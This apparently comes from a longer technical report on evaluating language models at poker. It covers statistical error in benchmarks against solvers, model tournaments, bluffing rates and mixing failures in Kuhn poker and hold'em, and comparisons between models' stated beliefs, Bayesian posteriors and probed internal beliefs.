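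In the published benchmark's headline results, the figure after the ± sign is one standard error for the GPT-5 models and 1.96 standard errors for the rest. This makes GPT-5.3 look much more precisely measured than Claude Opus 4.6. The table above gives one standard error for every model.

To compare two models, the reader has to combine their errors by squaring each, adding the squares and taking the square root. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 are 1.8 bb/100 apart with a combined error of 4.8, so the benchmark does not show which is better. GPT-5.3's leads over Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 are also within the combined error. Its lead of 15 bb/100 over Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly four combined errors and almost certainly real. Claude Opus 4.6 also finished ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by only slightly more than two combined errors.

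The simple players in the table provide a baseline for the scores. A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, which averages 75 bb/100. The measured loss was smaller, at 64.6, presumably because the opposing program sometimes folded first or didn't raise. Grok 4 lost 60 bb/100, slightly less than the player who always folds, but the difference is well within the error. GPT-4 would have lost less than half as much by folding every hand. GPT-5.4 did little better than folding when it answered without reasoning first, but its loss fell by about 40 bb/100 when it reasoned at length.

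Strong professionals win 5 bb/100 from other people, many of them weaker, and most would probably lose to GTO Wizard AI too. The 21 bb/100 difference between their win rate and a model's −16 against GTO Wizard AI therefore doesn't measure the gap in skill. Slumbot's loss of 19.4 bb/100 is a fairer comparison, although it dates from 2022 and the program may have improved since. It suggests that the best models in March 2026, with no special training for poker, lost to GTO Wizard AI at about the same rate as a former computer champion.

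The newest plain-prompt scores come from May 2026, when Li and colleagues used the same benchmark to test their system of expert advice. Without the advice, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. Both did slightly better than their predecessors did in March, but the differences are within the margin of error. The improvement is clear over a longer period, since GPT-4 lost ten times as much as GPT-5.5. GTO Wizard states on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* that no major language model has won. The May scores predate GPT-6 Astra, which broke even against equilibrium play in the smaller betting games of Shadarevian and colleagues, so current models may well do better at hold'em too.

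GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponent. Like an equilibrium player in Kuhn poker, it can therefore fail to punish a model that bluffs too often or too rarely, and the luck adjustment does not reveal this error. Provost and colleagues judge that an opponent that did adjust could probably win a good deal more from the models, based on which hands they chose to play before the flop.

### Tournaments between models

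Most public poker contests for language models don't include a solver among the players. In PokerBattle, held in late 2025, nine models played no-limit hold'em for several days. The blinds were $10 and $20 and each model started with $100,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. Feedbagel's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists 3,799 hands for each model and profits of $36,691 for OpenAI's o3, $33,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $28,796 for Grok.

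Those winnings come to 48, 44 and 38 bb/100. Players fold more at a full table, so results probably vary less from hand to hand than in heads-up play. But even if the standard deviation is 10 big blinds per hand, the standard error over 3,799 hands is 16 bb/100 for each model, which is larger than the gap between first and third place. The PokerBattle results are decent evidence that o3 could beat this group of opponents, but they give almost no reason to think it was better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

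Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) put 17 models at ten-seat tables for 20,000 hands in total. Each game lasted 100 hands. Chips carried over between hands, and a model that lost all its chips was out until the next game. Vals AI rated the models with TrueSkill, a Microsoft system that describes each player's skill as a bell curve and updates it according to who finished above whom. GPT-5.2 came first with a rating of 1,132. GPT-5.1 had placed seven positions below the older GPT-5, which could be a real decline or noise.

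To reduce the noise, Vals AI had its first ten models play ten sets of shuffled decks, with ten different seatings for each. The results still varied a lot, and a model that won with one seating went broke early with another. In one Vals AI example, several models held the same pair of aces in the same seat with the same final board. Their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467, in a game where everyone starts with 200 small blinds. Some of that difference comes from skill, but much of it depends on what the nine other players happened to do.

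Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, added heads-up no-limit hold'em to their Game Arena in February 2026. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) describes a leaderboard of models and a tournament among the top eight, held from 2 to 4 February and ending in a final. The leaderboard is the better guide to strength because a single unlucky match can eliminate a strong model from a tournament. Google's general method for ranking models in Game Arena, set out in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, is to have every model play every other many times.

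*Gaming tournament going on between AI versions* (Big Al, 2026) reposts an interview about the event by the poker professional Liv Boeree with someone from DeepMind. The interview's title gives the number of hands as 900,000. If eight models had shared those hands equally, each would have played 225,000, enough to reduce the standard error to about 3 bb/100. With more models, each would have played fewer hands.

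A large total number of hands can still leave a small sample per player. dev.fun (2026), a company that runs contests for AI agents, announced that agents in its six-player Poker Arena had played 1.2 million hands in the first week. The arena had more than 30,000 registered agents, so even if every table was full, they played at most 240 hands each on average. Entrants in the main contest combined different models with their own prompts, memory and sometimes solvers, so their results could not rank the underlying models even with more hands. A separate track for researchers gives every entrant the same model.

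Luck only partly explains why these contests produced different rankings. They also tested different models, at tables of two, six, nine or ten players, and used different scoring. TrueSkill ratings depend on finishing above other players, however small the lead, while PokerBattle scored models in dollars. A cautious model that survives while others go broke could therefore do well under TrueSkill but only moderately in PokerBattle.

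The opponents matter even more, because players win their chips from each other. Llama 4 lost all $100,000 of its money at PokerBattle, slightly more than the top three gained combined. In Ohanian's contest, GPT-5.2 won 143 bb/100, far more than any professional wins against people, and DeepSeek's losses equalled 88 per cent of the four winning models' total gains. A ranking from such a contest depends heavily on who was best at taking chips from the weakest player. That skill may count for little against opponents who make fewer mistakes. For example, a Grok model took third place at PokerBattle, but Grok 4 did no better against GTO Wizard AI than a player who folds every hand.

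A badly flawed strategy can turn a losing game into a winning one if the opponents have a flaw that it exploits. In Kuhn poker, a first player who bets every jack and every king bluffs far too much. But if the second player folds every queen to a bet and otherwise plays perfectly, the first player averages −1/2 with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and +1 with the king, for an overall gain of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If both sides played perfectly, the first player would lose 1/18 of a chip per hand. In a league full of players who fold too easily, this first player would finish near the top, and the win rates would not show that its bluffing was unsound.

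## Checking whether an agent bluffs at the right rate

Poker players often describe each other's style by an aggression factor, the number of bets and raises divided by the number of calls. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) had seven models play 1,000 hands of no-limit hold'em and found factors from 0.69 for Kimi K2 to 3.34 for Grok 4. Grok 4 also got the highest bluffing score, which rewarded aggressive play with weak hands if it looked intentional and worked. An opponent deciding whether to call needs to know the ratio of bluffs to bets with good hands, which neither number measures.

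### Expected-value mistakes and frequency mistakes

Provost and colleagues divide poker mistakes into two types. An expected-value mistake is a move that never occurs in equilibrium play in that situation and loses chips on average against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is a move that sometimes occurs in equilibrium play, but that the player makes too often or too rarely. In Kuhn poker, opening with a bet on the queen is an expected-value mistake and loses an average of a sixth of a chip each time. Opening with a bet on every jack is a frequency mistake, because an equilibrium player makes that bet at most one time in three.

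A match against a fixed equilibrium program such as GTO Wizard AI reveals only mistakes that lower an agent's expected winnings. An equilibrium player mixes two moves only when both earn the same on average, so making one of them too often loses nothing until the opponent reacts. Provost and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who always picks rock breaks even against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, but an opponent who noticed the habit would pick paper every time.

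Murgoci and colleagues wrote several flawed Kuhn poker players, and the two that broke even against equilibrium play made only frequency mistakes. One never bluffs and the other bets every jack. A third player makes expected-value mistakes by betting every queen and folding the king to 40% of bets. The equilibrium strategy won 0.166 chips per hand from this player, about three quarters of the 0.217 a best response would have won. Hold'em is complicated enough that models still make many expected-value mistakes, so their losses to GTO Wizard AI are informative.

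### Bluffing rates in Kuhn poker

*Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed bluffing rates for language models in Kuhn poker. It tested whether a model plays equally well in different languages by having three small open models, each with roughly four billion parameters, play against copies of themselves through prompts in eight languages. Native speakers checked the translations. Each model played 28,800 games of Kuhn poker. The table shows how often each model bet when it could check or bet, averaged over the languages, with the lowest and highest rates for any single language in brackets.

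| Player | Bets the jack (%) | Bets the queen (%) | Bets the king (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.7 (0.8–2.4) | 55.1 (41.6–63.3) | 95.5 (92.2–98.3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 (22.5–47.4) | 71.7 (58.3–82.9) | 88.0 (75.3–95.2) |
| Ministral-3-3B | 44.4 (36.8–52.6) | 56.7 (46.4–66.6) | 71.8 (55.1–85.6) |
| Equilibrium with α = 1/3 | 33.3 | 0 | 100 |

The text of *Skill Issue* mistakenly gives 2.4 per cent as Gemma's highest rate of bluffing "with K". The full results show that the figure is for the jack.

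At equilibrium, a player in either seat bets the king three times as often as the jack. Gemma-4-E4B's ratio is 56 to 1, so when it bets, it almost always has a king or queen, and an opponent holding the queen can infer that it almost certainly has the king. Qwen3-4B's ratio is 2.6 to 1 and Ministral-3-3B's is 1.6 to 1. Cheng and colleagues call Gemma's play conservative and not necessarily optimal, which seems too mild given how far its ratio is from 3 to 1.

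If Gemma-4-E4B opens at its average rates and the opponent holds the queen, jacks make up 1.7 ÷ (1.7 + 95.5) of the bets the opponent faces, or just under 2 per cent. Compared with folding, calling gains three chips against a jack and loses one against a king, so each call loses 0.93 chips on average. An equilibrium opponent calls with a third of their queens, so one who folds every queen saves 0.31 chips per bet faced, or 0.05 chips per hand over all deals. This nearly equals the 1/18 of a chip that a perfect first player loses per hand.

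Gemma makes a separate mistake by opening with a bet on 55 per cent of its queens, which loses about 0.03 chips per hand even against an equilibrium opponent who never adjusts. A match against a solver would therefore reveal this smaller loss but miss the larger one. Ministral-3-3B makes a much worse expected-value mistake. It folded the king to a bet 16 per cent of the time, and each fold gave up three chips because the king always wins.

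Qwen3-4B comes closest to the right ratio on average, but its ratio varies widely between languages. A player holding the queen should call if jacks make up more than a quarter of the bets. Jacks make up 20 per cent of Qwen's bets in English, 21 per cent in Spanish and 22 per cent in French, so the best response in those languages is to fold every queen. In the other five languages, the share runs from 28 per cent in Malay to 37 per cent in Hebrew, so the best response is to call with every queen. This calculation assumes that Qwen bets at the same rates in both seats, because Cheng and colleagues report only the combined rates.

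These differences hardly showed in the results. In Kuhn poker, Qwen's margin of wins over losses differed by 0.13 per game between its best and worst languages, compared with 1.48 in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields. Luck limits how much results can vary in Kuhn poker. The opponent was also another copy of Qwen, which may have done little to exploit a wrong bluffing rate.

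### Ranges in hold'em

Hold'em has too many situations for a table like the one above, so Provost and colleagues looked at the first decisions of a hand. They sorted starting hands into the usual 169 types and drew a grid showing how each model played each type. When GPT-5.3 acted first, it raised and folded at different rates from GTO Wizard AI. It was easier to exploit in the big blind, where it responded to a raise by re-raising only with its very best hands and calling with almost all the rest.

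A re-raise from GPT-5.3 therefore reveals that it probably has a very good hand. An opponent who notices this can fold everything that does badly against the best hands, so GPT-5.3 wins less when it holds one. Its calls are informative too. A player who re-raises with every very good hand can't have one after only calling, so the opponent can bet heavily later in the hand with little risk of facing aces. GTO Wizard AI mixes its moves far more than the models do, so each move reveals less.

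Provost and colleagues did not measure how much an opponent could win from these habits, and their grids contain few observations of each hand. In 5,000 hands, a model acts first about 2,500 times and gets a given suited hand, such as king-nine, only seven or eight of those times. A player who correctly raised that hand 80 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of raising it all seven times, so the evidence for too little mixing is the pattern across the whole grid.

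The prompt may also have discouraged mixing. It told the model to maximise its expected value against a solver, and the model could do that by always choosing the same one of two equally good moves.

Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, avoided this problem by describing a hold'em situation after the flop, with two players left, and asking models for the equilibrium probability of each move. The average absolute difference between the models' probabilities and the solver's was 0.211 across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. With three possible moves, that means putting about 32 per cent of the probability on the wrong ones. The models' most frequent move matched the solver's only 57 per cent of the time.

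More reasoning did not clearly help. GPT-5.5 scored 0.158 on its low reasoning setting and 0.186 on high (lower is better), and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did slightly worse on high. The test hands were probably harder than average, because Wang and colleagues chose situations where the solver plays similar hands differently.

In one case, the player held a ten and a nine on a board of eight, six and five, and faced a raise. The model put most of its probability on folding, but the solver never folds this hand and mixes calling with raising. Wang and colleagues explain that a seven would give the player the best possible hand, and that a range without hands like this would be vulnerable whenever a seven came. The model correctly identified what kind of hand it held but didn't consider the hand's place in the range.

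### Randomising on request

Even a model that knows the right mixture may be unable to play it. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only twice in 100 tries when the stated probability was 45 per cent. Every model behaved much the same way, almost never answering "1" when the stated probability was below a half and almost always when it was above. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum had essentially no effect. In a matching game that calls for a mixed strategy, the models worked out the correct mixture but failed to play it.

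Telling a model what probabilities to use can even make it more predictable. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares the odds between a model's two leading answers with and without an instruction to choose between them in the ratio 7 to 3. The odds rose from about 665 to 1 without the instruction to about 2.5 million to 1 with it.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models. When the stated probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier option every time. Luna chose the less likely option in 6 of 960 replies, while correct randomising would have produced about 166. Reasoning doubled the average error of Qwen3.8, one of the open models, from 9 to 18 percentage points.

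A model with this habit would never bet the jack, even if told to bet it one time in three. This could explain why Gemma-4-E4B almost never bluffs, but so could a failure to think of bluffing. An experimenter could tell which explanation is right by reading the reasoning traces, or by asking the model how often it ought to bet the jack.

Letting a model see its past choices doesn't fix the problem. Foster had models make ten decisions in a row with their earlier choices in view. When asked to choose an option one time in three, Gemma 4 31B chose it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences. Independent random choices would have produced that result in about 12. In poker, a model that filled quotas this way would have a plausible bluffing rate over a session, but an attentive opponent could work out when the next bluff was due.

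With a random-number tool available, the average error for all six models fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3, about as close as samples of that size allow. But some models often didn't use the tool when Foster had them play matching pennies, where they had to work out the mixture for themselves. When the payoffs called for an unequal mixture from one of the players, Gemma 4 31B used the tool in only 7 per cent of decisions. An opponent who knew the models' habits could have earned about 4 to 14 per cent more than the equilibrium payoff against four of them. Haiku and Luna, which used the tool most of the time, showed no clear weakness.

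Giving the model a random number, through a tool or in the prompt, helps an experimenter tell whether it doesn't know the right bluffing rate or knows it but can't follow it. The experimenter should also run some games without the random number to see how predictable the model is when it plays unaided.

An overall rate close to the target doesn't prove that a model is mixing, either. In one version of Foster's game, Gemma 4 31B chose whichever move the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had swapped the order in half of the prompts, the model chose each move half the time, exactly as equilibrium requires. Qwen3-4B might similarly have reached its 34.5 per cent bluffing rate by, for example, bluffing nearly always in one seat and rarely in the other. To rule this out, the experimenter has to repeat the identical prompt many times and check how often the model chooses each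 move.

### Scoring single decisions

The simplest way to score a decision is to check whether it agrees with a solver. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,000 hold'em situations, each labelled with the solver's preferred move. A model gets one score for choosing the right type of move and a stricter one for also getting the bet size right. GPT-4 scored 66 per cent on the first and 54 per cent on the second. Such scores depend a good deal on the mix of situations. Zhuang and colleagues removed many hands that any player should fold, because otherwise a model could have scored close to 90 per cent by always folding.

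PokerBench includes only situations where the solver makes one move more than half the time, and it treats that move as the correct answer. Suppose the solver bets a certain hand 60 per cent of the time and checks it otherwise. A model that always bets scores 100 per cent on this decision, while one that copies the solver's mixture exactly averages 60. Zhuang and colleagues also set the temperature to 0.1 to get each model's most probable answer, so they would have seen little mixing in any case.

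The loss from this is easy to calculate in Kuhn poker. A player who knows the equilibrium with α = 1/3 but always makes the likelier move bets every king and never bluffs with the jack. With the queen, they call every bet after checking as first player, and fold to every bet as second player. They would match the solver's label on every decision and break even against the solver over both seats. But an opponent who knew their strategy would win a sixth of a chip per hand from them in either seat. A player who followed the equilibrium's probabilities would lose nothing on average over both seats to any opponent, yet would match the label on only two thirds of the mixed decisions.

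Some benchmarks instead accept any move the solver ever makes. This avoids penalising a player who mixes moves in the right proportions, but it also gives full marks to one who always makes the same move in a given situation. The blogger weyxie objects to this kind of scoring in *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute* because the proportions are what matter.

Agreement can still help gauge the strength of weak players, who make many expected-value mistakes. Zhuang and colleagues took three versions of a model from different stages of its training on PokerBench and had them play 50,000 hands against each other. The version with the higher score won every match, by 25 to 51 bb/100. The best version then lost to GPT-4 by 22 bb/100, despite scoring much higher on the benchmark. That match lasted only 1,000 hands, so luck could account for the result. But Zhuang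 and colleagues also found that GPT-4 played too aggressively and their model too passively, and that these errors happened to favour GPT-4.

Expected value lost is a better score than agreement because it measures how much each mistake loses. It is the solver's value for the situation minus the average value of the model's moves. In Kuhn poker, folding a king loses three chips and opening the betting with the queen loses one sixth of a chip, while agreement would count each as one error. But never bluffing with the jack and always bluffing with it both score a loss of zero, as they would in a match against the solver.

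Only the loss to a best response measures how much a player loses by bluffing at the wrong rate, and it can't be calculated from one decision. The scorer needs the model's probability of making each move with every hand it could hold in the situation, because the opponent's best reply to a bet depends on all the hands that would bet. Singla and colleagues instead scored "strategic mixing" by how varied a model's moves were in each betting round and seat, without regard to its cards, which is no substitute. A Kuhn player who opens with a bet on every king and checks everything else would look varied on such a measure, though the player always makes the same move with a given card. The equilibrium with α = 0, where the first player always checks, would get the lowest possible score for opening play.

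Nobody can collect all the probabilities in full hold'em, but an experimenter can reduce the game to its last betting round with fixed bet sizes, ask the model many times for its move with each possible hand, and compute the best response. With few samples, that best response will partly exploit chance patterns in the data and make the model look worse than it is. Foster dealt with this in matching pennies by randomly splitting the replies to each prompt in half, then using one half to choose the opponent's best move and the other to measure that move's winnings.

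The little evidence of this kind for poker is encouraging. In small games based on the river, weyxie measured how much value Claude models lost against equilibrium and against a best response. Without reasoning, all the models did poorly. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 worked out strategies at or near equilibrium, even as the games became more complicated. Claude Haiku 4.5 still did badly. These are informal notes without figures, so they are weak evidence. They are compatible with Foster's results, since a model can work out the right mixture of moves and still make the same move every time.

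## Comparing what an agent believes with what it does

Suppose an opponent in Kuhn poker bluffs far too often, and a model holding the queen keeps folding to its bets. The model may wrongly believe that this opponent rarely bluffs, or it may have noticed the bluffs and be folding anyway. The log records the same folds either way, so the experimenter also has to find out what the model believed.

In this test, the experimenter asks the model at each decision for the probability of each card the opponent might hold. The experimenter then compares this stated belief with the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from the deal and from how often the opponent makes each bet with each card. The experimenter also checks whether the model made the move that would earn most if its stated belief were true, and a model can pass either check while failing the other.

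### Measuring the error in a belief

Total variation distance measures how far apart two beliefs are. For each card, take the difference between the two probabilities and ignore its sign, then add up the differences and halve the total:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The result is how much probability would have to move between cards to turn one belief into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with no card in common.

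When a player holding the queen faces a bet from an equilibrium opponent, the posterior probability is 1/4 that the opponent holds the jack and 3/4 that the opponent holds the king. An even guess is off by 1/4 on each card, and half the sum of these errors is 0.25. Calling yields an average of 4p − 1 chips more than folding, where p is the probability that the opponent holds the jack.

| Stated chance of a jack | Distance from the posterior | Gain from calling, if the belief were true | Best response |
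|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | +1 chip | call |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | either |
| 0 | 0.25 | −1 chip | fold |

Guessing even odds and being certain that the opponent has a king are equally inaccurate, but they justify opposite moves. If a model states the exact posterior, calling and folding are both consistent with its belief, so this decision tests the model's consistency only if its belief is wrong.

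*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) uses total variation distance instead of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative. Kullback–Leibler divergence can become infinite when a model assigns zero probability to a card the opponent could hold, as in the bottom row of the table, and a single infinite value would make the average infinite.

The correct posterior depends on how the opponent bets. If the opponent bets every hand, a bet carries no information and even odds are correct. Kingston and colleagues scored beliefs against the equilibrium posterior whatever the opponent, so a model that recognised a constant bettor and gave even odds would have received an error of 0.25. When the opponent is another language model, the experimenter can sometimes base the posterior on that model's actual behaviour. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* gave the opposing model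 each possible card in turn and measured how likely it was to make the same bet.

The timing of the question about the model's belief also matters. If the model states its belief and its move in the same reply, writing one may influence the other. Asking in a separate prompt after the move avoids this, but the model may then make up a belief that played no part in choosing the move.

To find out why a model bluffed, an experimenter should ask how likely it thinks a fold is, as well as what card it thinks the opponent holds. Opening with a bet on the jack pays only if the opponent folds more than one time in three, so a model that expects a fold half the time should bluff and one that expects a fold one time in ten should not, even if they agree about the opponent's card. Kingston and colleagues asked only about the hidden state and assumed equilibrium play for the rest of the hand.

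### Stated beliefs in five games

Kingston and colleagues tested three open models, Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral NeMo 12B and OLMo 2 13B. The games were Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel (a bidding game with cards), Liar's Dice and a tiny version of Dark Hex, a board game in which players cannot see each other's pieces. Each model faced four opponents: a rule that always bets, a program that learned by playing itself, a CFR+ solver, and a program that computes the Bayesian posterior and plays a best response to it. In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, the fourth opponent used only its fallback strategy.

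The models played 10,000 hands for each combination of model, game and opponent, making 1,191,747 decisions in total. They played at temperature 0 with no memory of earlier hands. After each move, the model received a separate prompt that described the same situation without revealing the move, and had to state its belief about the opponent's hidden state. The prompt set out the Bayesian update in three steps.

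| Average distance from the posterior | Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral NeMo 12B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated belief, all decisions | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.283 |
| Uniform guess, all decisions | 0.353 | 0.342 | 0.349 |
| Never updating, all decisions | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.180 |
| Stated belief, after a player's first decision | 0.420 | 0.428 | 0.423 |
| Never updating, after a player's first decision | 0.491 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

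All three models did better than a uniform guess. In Kuhn poker, that guess was easy to beat because it was spread over all three cards, including the one in the model's own hand. Its distances would not be possible otherwise.

The models did worse on average than a player who never updates, but Kingston and colleagues gave that player the exact posterior at its first decision of each hand, which it then kept to the end. It therefore made no error at the first decision, and when it acted second, its starting belief already took account of the opponent's opening move. On later decisions, the models were about as accurate as that player, and Qwen was somewhat better. It is fairer to conclude that the models barely learned from the opponent's later moves than that updating made their beliefs worse.

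Qwen's answers in Kuhn poker are a clear example. In that game, only a first player who checks and then faces a bet makes a second decision. At those decisions, Qwen's belief was 0.50 away from the posterior, the same distance as an even split between the two possible cards. An even split can be that far off only when the opponent's card is certain, so Qwen must have held a jack or a king. An equilibrium opponent never bets the queen, so the bet revealed the opponent's card, but Qwen still gave even odds.

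In Leduc hold'em, between 5 and 10 per cent of the stated beliefs were wrong about which ranks the opponent could hold. Nearly all of these errors came after the public card matched the model's own, which leaves no card of that rank for the opponent. The prompt included this fact and an instruction to give that rank a probability of zero.

### Whether the moves followed the beliefs

A move chosen at random will sometimes be the best response to a model's stated belief. This happens half the time in Kuhn poker, but only 12 per cent of the time in Liar's Dice, which offers up to 12 moves. Kingston and colleagues therefore report how far a model's agreement with its own belief exceeds chance. Across all the games, the models put 39 to 53 per cent of their probability on a best response to their stated beliefs, compared with 36 to 38 per cent for random play.

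Those averages include situations in which a model made the same move whatever its cards, so any agreement was a coincidence. Kingston and colleagues separately analyzed the combinations of game and opponent in which the model's moves mostly depended on the state of the game. In these, agreement was above chance by 0.19 for Qwen and 0.17 for Mistral, and below chance by 0.04 for OLMo.

These three margins come from different games. Qwen's covers twelve combinations from Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, while Mistral's covers four in Kuhn poker and OLMo's covers four in Liar's Dice. The margins therefore cannot be used to rank the models, and OLMo's does not measure how it plays cards. In Kuhn poker alone, Qwen's move was the best response to its stated belief 63 per cent of the time and Mistral's 67 per cent, against 50 per cent by chance.

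Some of these contradictions were trivial. When an agent holds a jack and thinks the opponent is equally likely to hold either of the other two cards, betting and checking are worth the same at equilibrium. A solver's estimates of the two will differ slightly, though, and the scoring counted a move as wrong if its value was more than a millionth of a chip below that of the best move. When Kingston and colleagues treated moves within a hundredth of a chip as ties, agreement in Kuhn poker rose to 78 per cent for Qwen and 80 per cent for Mistral. Chance agreement rose by just as much, so the margins over chance stayed at 0.13 and 0.17.

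A more serious problem is that the belief prompt told the model to assume an opponent it could not exploit, while the action prompt did not describe the opponent. A model with the queen could reasonably answer that an unexploitable opponent has the jack no more than a quarter of the time, and still call because it suspects that the real opponent bluffs more. The scoring would count this as an inconsistency. Kingston and colleagues call the difference in framing the main alternative explanation for the low agreement, and they claim only that two outputs of the same agent did not match. They plan to repeat the test with matching prompts. They did not test reasoning models, so the results may not apply to stronger systems.

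### Play that ignores the cards

Kingston and colleagues call a decision state-blind if the model makes the same move whenever it has the same seat and legal moves. At temperature 0, OLMo was entirely state-blind in Kuhn poker, making the same move with a jack, a queen or a king. Mistral was also state-blind throughout Leduc hold'em.

Of the 60 combinations of model, game and opponent, 14 could not be tested because the model never saw two different situations from the same seat. In 16 of the other 46, every decision was state-blind, in 8 none were, and the remaining 22 fell in between. Constant play isn't always a fault, because the solver's preferred move never changed in 8 of the 46. Of the 38 combinations where it did change, 10 had only state-blind decisions.

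Measuring lost value would not have revealed OLMo's habit. In Kuhn poker, 83 per cent of its moves were within a hundredth of a chip of the best move, according to the solver, compared with 78 per cent for Qwen and 80 per cent for Mistral, which, unlike OLMo, varied their moves with their cards.

When Kingston and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.2, the number of completely state-blind combinations fell from 16 to 5, although slightly more combinations could be tested. OLMo's state-blind share in Kuhn poker dropped from 100 per cent to zero. A little randomness can by itself break up a fixed pattern of play, so the fall does not prove that the models had begun to base their actions on their cards. The stated beliefs hardly changed and were 0.252 to 0.298 from the posterior.

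The wording of the prompt also mattered. With an earlier prompt, OLMo's play in Kuhn poker mostly responded to the game state and Mistral's ignored it completely, the reverse of the later result. An experimenter who finds that a model ignores its cards should therefore try another temperature and prompt before calling this a property of the model.

### The knowing-doing gap

An easier approach is to read the reasoning trace and check whether the move follows from it. Lin, Dai and colleagues did this for Leduc hold'em and limit Texas hold'em in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, and called the mismatch between reasoning and move a "knowing-doing gap". In one example, Qwen2.5 3B held a three and a ten of different suits, reasoned correctly that the hand was weak and that folding was best, and then raised. Judged by the cards alone, this raise would count as a bluff.

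To measure such faults, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 traces from each of five models. It rated each trace from 0 (worst) to 2 (best) on whether the reasoning relies on game theory instead of rules of thumb, whether its facts are right, and whether the move matches the reasoning. Another 20 traces, written in the style of a professional, scored 2 on all three scales. The table gives the scores for Leduc hold'em.

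| Model | Game-theoretic reasoning | Correct facts | Move matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

The limit hold'em scores follow much the same pattern. No model was fully consistent, but inconsistency was a smaller problem than the other two faults, at least in the smaller models. Qwen2.5 3B got most of its facts wrong and still scored 1.53 for making the move it had argued for. Lin and colleagues also describe GPT-4o dismissing a king and a ten as weak and preferring to fold, although an equity calculator gives that hand about 60 per cent. GPT-4o's move matched its reasoning, but it had misjudged the hand.

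With only 20 traces, lowering one score from 2 to 0 reduces the average by 0.1, so the difference between 1.87 and 1.85 is not meaningful. GPT-4.1-mini also graded its own work. And a judge can only check the move against the reasons the model wrote down, which may just justify a move it would have made anyway. Kingston and colleagues calculate the best response instead of using a judge, but they learn nothing about the model's reasons.

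Lin and colleagues also had eight models play 100 games against each of four conventional poker programs, dealing 50 games and then repeating them with the seats swapped. In Leduc hold'em, GPT-4.1-mini averaged a gain of 14 chips per match, GPT-4o a gain of 9 and o4-mini a loss of 2.6. Qwen2.5 3B lost 135.5. (The text of the paper credits GPT-4o with results of +41.5, +60.5 and −22 against three of the programs, but these belong to GPT-4.1-mini in the full results.)

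A player can win or lose up to about 14 chips in one game of Leduc hold'em. If a player typically wins or loses 4 chips per game, the total over 100 games has a standard error of about 40 chips, and the average total over four such matches has a standard error of about 20. The smallest model's heavy losses are therefore real, but the order of the top three is not established. In limit hold'em, o4-mini lost 105 chips to one program and won 111 from another. Lin and colleagues concluded that the models needed outside help with the calculations, and built ToolPoker, which consults a solver.

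### Beliefs read from a model's activations

A model's stated belief may be less accurate than the information it has available when it chooses a move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested this in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B by recording activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, just before each model chose its move. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict something hidden from the model, such as an opponent's card. They called the probe's estimate the model's internal belief and compared it with the model's answer to a direct question.

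The researchers tried this on five hidden quantities. Two were the opponent's strategy and the Nash equilibrium in repeated games where both players simultaneously choose one of two moves. The third was an opponent's card in an enlarged Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. The last two came from The Chameleon, a party game in which one player does not know the secret word and tries to blend in. They were the secret word and that player's identity.

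The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five quantities, including the card in Kuhn poker, but not for the secret word. The researchers attributed this exception to the cruder method they used for the word. They could not use their standard probe because the possible words, unlike the cards in poker, have no order.

The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on about 1,300 games of poker with the cards revealed, whereas the model had to answer without any examples. The probe itself might therefore have learned that big bets tend to mean high cards. To check for this, the researchers trained an equally simple formula on the visible facts of the game instead of the activations. The formula did no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the model must have inferred these itself. But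 they ran that check only on the two-move games, with Llama, so it remains unclear how much of the inference in poker came from the model and how much from the probe.

The internal beliefs also got worse as a game went on. At first they changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and followed it more closely than the stated beliefs did. By the third turn in Kuhn poker, the correlation between the actual changes and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its starting value, and the models were reacting too little to new bets.

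### From internal beliefs to moves

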